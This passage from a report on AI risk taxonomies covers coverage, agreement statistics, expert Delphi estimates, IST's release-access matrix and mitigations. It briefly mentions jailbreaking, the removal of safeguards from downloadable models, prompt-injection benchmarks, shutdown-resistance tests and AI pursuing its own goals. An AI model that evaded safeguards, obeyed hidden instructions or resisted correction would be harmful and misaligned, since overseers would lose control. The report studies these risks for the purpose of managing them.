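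3. **Agreement.** Do two people sort the same case alike?
4. **Measurement.** Can anyone measure the risk that the category names?

### Coverage

The result of a coverage test depends on where the cases come from. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of the risks from AI agents at work. They had a language model invent 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, and added 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with agents. They then tried to fit these cases into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks and extended it where groups of cases did not fit. The extended taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. One category, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from the real cases, so a team that relied on the language model alone could have missed it.

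La Malfa and colleagues next looked for each of their 15 categories in ten other classifications, including TASRA and the MIT AI Risk Repository, and recorded a full match, a partial match or none. Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of the ten, and physical risks in seven. Organisational risks had the least coverage. Operational failures, such as an agent causing downtime, had no full match and were missing from eight classifications. Strategic failures also had no full match and were missing from seven.

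A company that borrowed one of those ten lists would probably find no heading for an agent that halts work in its warehouse. This gap can reflect a list's scope rather than a flaw in it. TASRA, for example, classifies harm to whole societies, and a lost working day mostly harms the employer.

The comparison could also find gaps only in the other ten classifications, because La Malfa and colleagues looked up only their own 15 categories and so would have missed any risk they had left out. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work at the AI auditor Eticas, point out this weakness of one-way comparisons in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* and check in the other direction. They took the 12 risk areas in a guide to generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, and looked for each one in their own taxonomy. It covered seven directly and four partially, but did not cover intellectual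 property. Eticas lists this as a gap because auditing a system cannot settle questions of copyright or patents.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, also checked their taxonomy against MIT's. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then grouped the concerns in those posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without being given any existing taxonomy. Two researchers compared these with MIT's 24 subdomains and judged that they covered 13 fully and eight partly, and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm and AI welfare.

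Competitive dynamics was one of the eight partial matches, and the only corresponding subcategory was "misleading AI capabilities and vendor hype". Even calling this a partial match seems generous, because a company can exaggerate what its product does without rushing it, and a laboratory can skip a safety test without advertising anything.

The weak match for racing is due mainly to the use of Reddit posts. People post about what happens to them, and customers cannot see when a laboratory skips a test. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public. The posts did include harms that MIT's list does not name, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion and the extra work that falls on staff when an employer adopts AI too early. A fair test of coverage should therefore use cases from several sources, including incident reports,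 expert scenarios and complaints from users.

### Overlap

If an organisation wants to add up its cases or give each one to a single team, each case should fit only one category. For other purposes, a taxonomy can work with overlapping categories, as the EU's Code of Practice does with its four risks.

One quick check is to compare the categories' definitions. La Malfa and colleagues scored every pair of their categories for similarity, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.01 for vocabulary. Because terms such as "skill erosion" and "deskilling" use different words for much the same thing, they also used a model to compare meanings, which gave an average of 0.24. Both averages are low, but a few of the 105 pairs could still be nearly the same.

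Categories can also have completely different definitions and still cover the same case. Suppose an agent misreads a pharmacy's stock report and orders no insulin. The pharmacy turns patients away for a day and loses money. The workplace taxonomy has separate categories for erroneous actions, operational failures and financial losses, and this case fits all three. Their definitions share few words because they describe different stages of the same event.

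A taxonomy's maker can find this kind of overlap only by sorting cases. The usual solution is a tie-break rule, such as "record the first thing that went wrong" or "record the most serious harm". A family doctor who tried the workplace taxonomy liked that it recorded the danger to a patient from a wrong prescription, but thought MIT's domain taxonomy stressed the technical failure. Either emphasis is acceptable, but an organisation that mixes the two will not be able to compare its records.

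### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to measure agreement is to have two people sort the same cases separately and count how often they match. This flatters the category, because two people who guessed would sometimes match as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

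Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each one describes loss of human oversight:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **First coder: no** | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 75 reports, so pₒ = 0.75. The first coder says yes to 45% of the reports and the second to 40%, so by chance both would say yes to 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%. Both would say no to 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.51, so κ = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49. The coders achieved roughly half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

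Both coders said yes to only 30 of the 55 reports that got a yes from at least one of them. A regulator that looked only at their totals, 45 and 40, could easily miss this and think that the coders had found the same problem.

To raise kappa, the maker should read the 25 reports that caused disagreement. Perhaps ten of the 15 that only the first coder accepted are about reviewers who approve answers without reading them. The first coder considered the check lost, but the second did not, because a person was still assigned to review the answers. The maker could add a sentence to the definition: "A check is lost if the reviewer approves without reading." If both coders then accept those ten, they agree on 85 reports, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.70. The maker should then repeat the test on new reports, because the new sentence was written to fit the old ones.

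A higher kappa does not always mean a better category. The coders would probably agree even more if the definition covered only cases in which a manager had formally removed the approval step. But that narrower definition would leave out reviewers who approve everything without reading it, who may be the more common problem.

### Agreement in real studies

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. In one of Rowe and colleagues' checks, two researchers judged whether a language model had correctly identified why people wrote their posts. They agreed on nine of the 12 labels (75%), yet kappa was 0. This would happen if one researcher accepted all 12 labels and the other accepted nine, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 75%.

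Rowe and colleagues therefore report a second measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.68 for the same 12 labels. The two measures are close when the answers are more evenly balanced, as for the 100 invented reports, where AC1 is 0.51 and kappa is 0.49.

Their other results include:

| What two researchers judged | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model was right that a post did or did not concern AI harm (100 posts) | 90.0% | 0.783 | 0.815 |
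| Whether all, some or none of the model's category labels were right (60 posts) | 71.7% | 0.309 | 0.645 |
| Whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each MIT subdomain (24 subdomains) | 87.5% | 0.790 | 0.822 |

The researchers agreed well on whether a post concerned AI harm, but much less on which harms it described. Rowe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague posts and blurred boundaries between harms. Kappa is low partly because most answers were the same, but the raw agreement of 71.7% is also modest.

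In the two checks on posts, the researchers judged labels that a model had already suggested. A plausible suggestion can sway both people the same way, so two people labeling posts without suggestions might agree less often. The comparison with MIT's subdomains is closer to a real test because each researcher chose the answer independently.

An agreement figure from Li and colleagues needs even more caution. One author recorded whether each of 45 safety benchmarks and related resources covered each of ten risks, giving 450 answers. Three language models then reviewed the answers and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. The models could see the original answers, and Li and colleagues warn that the figure probably overstates reliability and does not replace a second human coder.

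### Coding incident databases

Incident databases put categories to work on events that have already happened, most of them known only from news reports. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe the taxonomies behind the main ones. The AIAAIC repository, which holds more than 2,200 incidents from the media, has its own. The AI Incident Database uses several, including one that CSET adapted for it and another called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Each would record different facts about a pharmacy chatbot that recommends twice the safe dose:

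| Taxonomy | What coders record | The pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC | Sector, technology, purpose and impacts | Health; chatbot; answering customers; injury |
| CSET | Whether harm is tangible, and whether it happened or could reasonably have happened | Tangible; a "harm event" if the customer is injured, a "harm issue" if not |
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure | Answering questions; a language model; cause perhaps unknown |

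Coders should easily agree on the sector, but agreeing on the technical cause is likely to be much harder, because a journalist can report that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer without knowing whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or a database. If the form has no "unknown" option, coders have to guess, and they will often guess differently.

Rowe and colleagues note that the OECD's incident monitor uses language models to catalogue more than 17,000 incidents from the news. With so many cases, an organisation also needs to test whether the model sorts them as a trained person would. In the Reddit study, the researchers accepted 89.2% of the model's category labels. That is a good result for a system choosing among 59 labels, but it does not account for labels the model missed.

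### Measurement

Two people can agree on what a risk is without knowing how to find out whether a particular system has it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues' main criticism of existing taxonomies is that they don't explain how to find out. At least 74 taxonomies exist, and almost all only name and sort risks. The MIT repository is the most comprehensive, but its entry on privacy doesn't include what test a company should run or what result should worry it.

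Galdon Clavell and colleagues show what they think is missing by taking one risk, the leaking of personal data, from definition to result:

1. They specify how the leak happens. Here, someone puts personal data into a conversation and the model later reveals it to another person.
2. They choose a number to measure, which is the share of trials in which the data appears in the model's answer.
3. They vary the pressure on the model. In the first set of trials it sees no example of a leak, in the second it sees one, and in the third it sees three.

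An early version of GPT-4 leaked email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials. Reporting only the 45% average would hide the most useful finding, that the leak rate rose from 0% to 51% after a single example. The figures come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, so they illustrate the method rather than how a current product would perform.

The reply to this criticism is that MIT's catalogue was never meant to show how to measure each risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues concede this and say it is not a flaw in a review of other people's lists. The reply is fair, since a maker needs a broad catalogue for a coverage test. The criticism applies better to a company that treats a risk as dealt with once it is listed.

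Eticas has not fully solved the problem either. It has published its complete method, including the thresholds for judging results, for only this one risk, and keeps the rest for its own auditors. It has tried the whole process on examples from only two of its ten top-level categories, privacy and bias. Outsiders cannot yet check whether the approach works as well for the other eight.

Its rule for setting boundaries is useful even so. If checking a risk takes two different methods, Eticas splits the category, and if auditors would always test two risks together, it merges them. Applied to loss of human oversight, the rule supports giving each route its own entry:

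- To find out whether people have handed over a decision, an auditor can read the system's settings.
- To find out whether a pharmacist still checks answers properly, the auditor can slip ten wrong ones into her queue and count how many she approves, as long as none of them reaches a customer.
- To find out whether a system resists correction, researchers can run shutdown tests like Palisade's.

The race dynamics category fits this approach less well, because no experiment on a model can show why its developer skipped a test. An investigator would need the developer's records, which are harder to get than a benchmark score, but that difficulty doesn't justify leaving racing out of a taxonomy.

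### Whether tests of one risk agree

Two tests meant to measure the same risk should give broadly similar results. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four benchmarks for AI agents and compared the safety rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign that the rankings agreed. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests, and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

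This is good evidence that no single benchmark can represent "safety" as a whole. It is weaker evidence that the categories themselves are faulty, because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still be bad at spotting hidden instructions.

Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and their results conflict. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had the worst possible score on AgentDojo and a perfect score on InjecAgent. A company that ran only one of these tests could reach the opposite conclusion from a company that ran only the other. The results don't show whether the two benchmarks rank models similarly, because ten of the 12 models tied for first place on InjecAgent with a perfect score of zero.

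The number of benchmarks for a category is also a poor guide to how well anyone can measure it. Li and colleagues found seven benchmarks that mainly concern an agent's memory, but none that tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions during compaction. Of the 40 main benchmarks they reviewed, 24 measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refused every request could get an excellent score on them.

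### Signs of a failing category

Some problems appear only after people have used a taxonomy for a while, such as a category that collects the cases people can't place elsewhere. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to sort five cases each under three taxonomies. With MIT's domain taxonomy, 52% of their choices went to one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The taxonomy's overall success rate was about 97%, similar to the other two, so a coverage test alone would not have revealed the problem.

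The test was hard for MIT's taxonomy because all the cases were about agents at work, which La Malfa and colleagues had designed their own taxonomy to cover. The domain also has six subdomains, which would separate some of the cases. Their taxonomy did slightly better. Workers rated it 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 5.46 for the generative AI taxonomy it was developed from.

A large category can still be coherent. "Erroneous actions" holds 31% of the invented workplace scenarios, but it has clear subcategories for agents that misread a situation and agents that give bad advice. A better sign of a problem than size is that the cases in a category have little in common and need different remedies. "User frustration" applies to 45% of posts in the Reddit taxonomy, largely because people who suffer some other harm are usually frustrated as well. Frustration would be more useful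 as a separate note on each case.

When many reports are coded under the same two categories, the categories may not be distinct, and the maker should check the overlap in both directions. Suppose 90 of the 100 reports under "overreliance" also appear under "lost oversight". If "lost oversight" has 100 reports too, the two are probably one category. If it has 300, "overreliance" is probably a subcategory of it. If one category tends to cause the other, as racing can cause a rushed launch, the maker should keep both and link them.

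Double coding can also make test results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that the six benchmarks that mainly cover privacy all test it together with something else, such as resistance to hidden instructions. A poor score could mean either that the agent is careless with personal data or that it is easy to trick.

The meaning of a category's name can also change over time. "Capability overhang" now refers to at least four different gaps. "Governance" is starting to vary in meaning too. MIT's "governance failure" covers inadequate rules and oversight, while the closest category in the Reddit taxonomy covers wrongly banned accounts and missing customer support. Merging the two sets of records by name would produce a meaningless total.

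Sometimes a taxonomy's maker changes the meaning of a category on purpose. Eticas changed the name of its category for leaks of personal data to "sensitive information leakage" and widened it to include confidential business data. The number of recorded leaks could then rise without any system becoming less safe. Eticas keeps the old name as a link to the new one and records which version of the taxonomy each audit used. An organisation tracking a trend across such a change should also re-sort some of its old cases under the new definition, to see how much of any increase comes from the change in definition.

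## Rating and ranking the risks

Once different people can sort the same report into the same category, an organisation can ask how much each category matters. IST's working group rated how six risks change as a laboratory releases more of a model, while MIT's researchers asked 272 experts how much harm 24 risks could cause within five years.

### IST's matrix

Brammer's matrix has a row for each risk category and a column for each access level, from fully closed (0) to fully open (6). The working group gave each cell one of five ratings.

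| Risk | 0: Closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
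| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The matrix is most useful when read along a row. Suppose a laboratory offers a model through a query API and is considering letting approved users download it. The risk of malicious use would rise from low-medium to medium-high and the risk of compliance failure from low to medium, while the risk of reinforcing bias would fall from high to medium.

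Comparing the ratings within a column is less reliable, because Brammer does not give a probability or an amount of harm for each rating. A "medium" for bias may be much less serious than a "medium" for malicious use. Brammer also treats unknowns as a reason to expect more risk, so a high rating can mean that a risk is dangerous or that nobody understands it well.

### The reasons for each row

**Malicious use** rises with each level of access because criminals need less money and skill. With a closed model, they would have to build their own version. With a query API, they can try "jailbreaking", which means wording requests to get around the model's safeguards. Once they can download the model, they can remove the safeguards altogether.

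The most direct evidence for this row is the experiment that cheaply removed Llama 2-Chat's safety training. Brammer uses it to support the high rating for fully open models, but Llama 2 had a restrictive licence and was not fully open. The experiment therefore suggests that the two download levels also deserve a high rating.

**A race to the bottom** is rated medium-high for gated downloads and high for ungated ones, because gating may let a developer keep its model from competitors. Every rating in this row is based on the assumption that the winner takes all.

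The rating for **capability overhang** drops back to low when outsiders use a model through an API. They may still find surprising abilities, but the developer can watch how they use the model and withdraw access. It has no such control over what readers do with a technical paper. The ratings in this row therefore depend more on how well a developer could contain a surprise than on how often surprises occur. Brammer bases them on limited research and the group's consensus.

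**Compliance failure** and **taking the human out of the loop** have identical ratings at all seven levels. Both risks start to rise when the developer loses control of copies of its model. This is reasonable, but it means readers cannot use the matrix to distinguish the two risks. The ratings for taking the human out of the loop also rest entirely on the group's judgement.

The rating for **reinforcing bias** fluctuates because wider access helps outsiders find a model's biases but also exposes more people to them. Query APIs get the highest rating because ChatGPT and similar services have millions of users, who can see only the model's answers. Brammer thinks downloadable models reach fewer people because running them takes expensive hardware. These models are also easier to examine, but corrections may not reach copies already downloaded.

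The number of users affects the rating in this row but apparently not in the malicious use row, where the popularity of query APIs could have justified a higher rating. The low rating for publishing a paper is also hard to apply because it seems to cover only the effect of the paper itself. A laboratory that publishes a paper usually also has a model, which may be closed, hosted or downloadable, and the matrix has no rule for combining the paper's rating with the model's.

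### How well the ratings have lasted

The low risk ratings given to closed models have held up worst, as the Medicare breach by an unreleased model shows. A laboratory would need a second scale to rate how much its model can access.

Attackers have also found hosted models useful. The Chinese state-sponsored group that built a scaffold around Claude Code in 2025 used a tool that Anthropic controlled. Hosting therefore does not prevent serious misuse, but downloadable models are not necessarily as safe, since a company can at least cut off a hosted user.

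The evidence on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly supports the high ratings for malicious use. Brammer noted in 2023 that laboratories were releasing small but powerful models that would be easier to run. The inference gains of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, suggest that criminals may need less hardware than the working group assumed.

Small models also weaken the case for giving bias only a medium rating at the download levels, because more people can run them. And another company could download a biased model and offer it to millions of customers through its own website.

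None of this evidence measures how much harm a change in access causes. A better test would compare the misuse of similar models that differ mainly in how their developers released them. Without such a test, the matrix is more useful as a list of questions to ask before a release than as a measurement of the risk.

### How the Delphi study worked

The Delphi method collects expert opinions over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three:

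1. In September 2025, the experts answered an online survey separately and could explain their answers.
2. In October, they saw how everyone had answered, along with other experts' anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers.
3. In November, they did this again with the results of the second round.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the rest, and sharing reasons helps people notice that they have misunderstood a question, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real. The later surveys were pre-filled with each person's previous answers, which saved time but may have encouraged people to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

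For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

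The experts also rated how vulnerable groups and industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They then chose the risks that worried them most, up to three of the 24.

### The harm scale

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, democracy and the environment. The levels for two of them are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
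| 1: Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2: Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3: Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4: Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5: Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

This scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a pilot test, the catastrophic level started at $10 billion, but some existing risks already cause that much damage each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion without extending the level below it, and one expert asked where to put losses in that range.

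Experts also seem to have counted losses differently. One treated $20 billion a year in AI-related scam losses as catastrophic, apparently because they would total $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that it would also count as a catastrophe if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, even if AI made society richer overall. A catastrophe in this study can therefore be a single disaster, many small losses, or a large loss that comes with larger benefits.

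### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The five with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
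| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The confidence intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the full range of individual opinions. They overlap so much that the exact order of the five means little.

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th in severity, although it was the eighth most common choice when experts picked their main concerns. The welfare of AI systems also received low ratings, but the scale was designed to measure harm to people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues caution against taking those ratings as evidence that the issue is unimportant.

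Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

**Competitive dynamics** fell from 16.6% to 7%. One expert thought developers could reduce racing fairly easily by setting up a jointly owned insurer, using it to check one another's safety, and sharing research, but was less sure this would work between countries. Another expected the pressure to release dangerous products to be even stronger than in the car and chemical industries, because the winner might take the whole market. The panel's average suggests some optimism about managing the race, but a risk that starts high also has more room to fall, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

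**Governance failure** had about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and between 5% and 10% with mitigations. One expert put the business-as-usual chance at 40%, reasoning that bad governance leads to racing and unsafe deployment.

**Loss of human agency** also had a chance of between 5% and 10% with mitigations. One expert put it at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, and thought that cheap controls would do little about a gradual loss of influence. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off. The experts rated AI that pursues its own goals separately, at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations, so neither estimate covers all forms of lost oversight.

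MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the study's results online, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That is a good reason to take the results seriously, but only if the experts' estimates are roughly right.

### Whom the experts held responsible

The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, as most responsible for addressing the risks. Both typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Users and the wider public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but the wider public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable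 industries.

Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem here, because a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden while much of the benefit goes to others. They point out that aviation and medicine have a similar divide between those who can prevent harm and those who suffer it, but have enforceable standards and liability rules.

The definition of responsibility combines whether a group ought to act, whether it can, and whether it helps to cause the harm. A group can meet some of these criteria and not others. One expert gave governance bodies a low score for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come to court. Someone who focused mainly on the power to act could reasonably give them a high score. Another expert argued that when a call centre replaces its staff with chatbots, the call centre, not the company that made the chatbots, should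 look after those workers. More data would not settle these disagreements, because they are partly about what people owe one another.

### The spread of opinion and the limits of the sample

The panel disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Estimates of average harm clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply on the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and other risks with little historical evidence.

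The experts also disagreed about priorities. Only 26.8% of them put weapons and cyberattacks among their three main concerns, and that was the most common choice. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices, although it tied for the highest severity score. This may be partly because all the experts answered the question about concerns, but only those who claimed relevant knowledge rated severity.

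The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable, especially at the top of the scale. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and most experts chose the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

The sample has several weaknesses:

- **Different people rated different risks.** Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 68 for competitive dynamics, 127 for loss of human agency and 155 for governance failure. People may choose to work on risks that already worry them, and one group may be more pessimistic than another.
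- **Many experts chose to take part.** The team could track 826 invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. Others came through channels that included a public form where people could nominate themselves.
- **Some groups had few members.** About 79% of the experts came from North America or Europe, and 68% were men. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies.
- **Knowing about a risk is different from forecasting it well.** Subject experts often give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, although at least one defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million.

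The survey also ended before the incidents and pauses of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face might have made some experts more worried about dangerous capabilities, while the pauses might have made others less worried about racing.

### Likelihood times severity

A common way to rank risks is to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity. If a pharmacy's chatbot has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million loss this year, the expected loss is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. The pharmacy can compare this with a 10% chance of losing $50,000, which has an expected loss of $5,000.

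This works because probabilities and dollars are real quantities. Many organisations instead score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. These scores are **ordinal**, which means they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad; on the Delphi study's scale, it can be 10,000 times as bad.

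Suppose an organisation uses that scale for two invented risks:

| | Frequent billing errors | A rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 95%, scored 5 | 5%, scored 2 |
| Loss if it happens | $10 million, scored 3 | $100 billion, scored 5 |
| Scores multiplied | 15 | 10 |
| Expected loss | $9.5 million | $5 billion |

The scores rank the billing errors first, although the expected loss from the catastrophe is more than 500 times larger.

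The Delphi study avoids multiplying scores by asking for the probability of each level of harm. However, its average severity treats the five levels as evenly spaced. A risk certain to cause substantial harm averages 3, as does a risk with an equal chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The study's results show a milder version of this problem. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe differ by almost five percentage points.

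An organisation with usable estimates of probability and loss should multiply them. If it can only say that a risk is "likely" or "severe", it should keep the likelihood and severity ratings separate and decide in advance which combinations need attention first. For example, it might review every risk that could be catastrophic, however unlikely, before any risk that could only be minor.

### Counting racing twice

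Even good estimates give the wrong total if the same harm appears in more than one row. Suppose that racing raises the chance that a laboratory releases an unsafe model this year, and that one unsafe release in five causes a serious incident. With invented numbers:

| | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsafe release | 4% | 10% |
| Chance that an unsafe release causes a serious incident | 20% | 20% |
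| Chance of a serious incident | 0.8% | 2% |

The laboratory's risk of a serious incident is 2%, and racing accounts for 1.2 percentage points of it. If the laboratory lists "serious incident" at 2% and "racing" as a separate risk at 1.2%, the total comes to 3.2%, which counts the 1.2 points from racing twice.

The laboratory should instead record racing as a cause of the incident and note there how much it contributes. This also makes it easier to see what a remedy would achieve. An agreement that halved racing's effect would cut the chance of an unsafe release from 10% to 7%, and the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1.4%.

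The contributions of different causes may not sum to the total risk either. Suppose a law requiring safety tests would have prevented every extra release that racing caused. Either ending the race or passing the law would remove the same 1.2 percentage points of risk. A laboratory that assigned 1.2 points to racing and another 1.2 to the missing law would attribute 2.4 points to the two causes, more than the total risk of 2%.

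The categories in the Delphi results also overlap. If a laboratory rushed out a model without proper regulation and someone used it to make a biological weapon, the catastrophe could fall under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the last two overlap in practice, but also say MIT's taxonomy was designed to have mutually exclusive categories.

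Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and it cannot be calculated from the 24 separate answers. Adding a 10% chance for each of the 18 highest-rated risks would give 180%, which is impossible. Treating the risks as independent would give 85%, but that would also be wrong, because several of them could lead to the same event.

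## Turning categories into mitigations

Once an organisation has chosen which risks to prioritise, it must decide what to do about each one and who should do it. The name of a category is rarely enough to decide this. "Loss of human oversight" could require more pharmacists, a better approval screen or a stronger sandbox, depending on how oversight is lost.

### Five questions for each category

An organisation can get from a category to a measure by answering five questions:

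1. How does the risk lead to harm?
2. At what point could someone interrupt it?
3. Who is able to act at that point?
4. What should they do?
5. What would show that it works?

Suppose a pharmacist has to approve every answer her chatbot gives, and on busy days she approves them unread. A customer could then take the wrong dose. The pharmacy is best placed to stop this before the answer goes out, because the chatbot's developer doesn't know how busy she is. The pharmacy could send her only the answers about doses. If customers ask 300 questions in an hour and 45 are about doses, she would have 80 seconds for each answer instead of 12.

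The pharmacy can test whether this works by planting wrong answers in her queue before and after the change and comparing how many she catches. It should also read a sample of the answers that now skip her, because the software that picks out dosage questions might miss some. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a measure can itself be a source of risk. Their catalogue lists both risk sources and measures for general-purpose AI. It describes each measure but deliberately leaves out when to use it, so a reader still has to work through the first three questions.

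Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues consider this arguably the hardest step, because it takes moral as well as technical judgement. In older industries, engineers can often look up an approved threshold in a technical standard, but frontier AI developers cannot. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that neither the safety team nor its managers should decide alone what risk society ought to accept.

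### What laboratories, deployers and regulators can each do

The table applies the last three questions to the four categories with the most disputed definitions. "Capability overhang" here means abilities that developers did not foresee or that their tests missed.

| Category | Laboratory | Deployer | Regulator | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Keep planned tests when a rival releases first; agree shared limits | Ask for safety evidence before buying | Set a minimum standard for every competitor | Laboratories keep their tests when a rival gains ground |
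| Capability overhang | Let outsiders test before release; retest with better tools | Limit what the system can reach; report surprises | Require retesting and reporting after release | Outsiders find fewer dangerous surprises with the same effort |
| Compliance failure | Give someone the power to stop a release that breaks a rule | Train staff and keep records | Audit companies and penalise breaches | Equally thorough audits find fewer breaches |
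| Loss of human oversight | Build in ways to pause and override the system | Restore approval for risky actions and give reviewers time | Specify which decisions need a person | Reviewers catch planted errors; shutdown drills succeed |

No single company can end the race between AI developers, because it cannot control its rivals. If one of five competing companies restores a month of safety tests, its own models should become safer, but the other four still have the same reasons to hurry.

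A pharmacy that has turned off its pharmacist approval step can turn it back on the same day, which protects its customers whatever other pharmacies do. Over time, competition can still push the pharmacy to drop the step, because rivals without it can charge less. A rule that applied to every pharmacy would make the step easier to keep.

Competing laboratories can still cooperate on some safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. A laboratory that shares a better way to detect hacking gives away little of its commercial lead. Sharing does not remove the pressure to release early, but it can make precautions easier for everyone.

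### Malicious use across the AI lifecycle

IST turned its own taxonomy into measures one category at a time. It began in June 2024 with a report on malicious use by Louie Kangeter, which used a framework that divides the life of an AI system into seven stages. Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2025), in *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, describe the stages as follows:

1. collecting and preparing data
2. designing the model's architecture
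3. training and evaluating the model
4. deploying it
5. building applications on it
6. designing how users interact with it
7. monitoring and maintaining it

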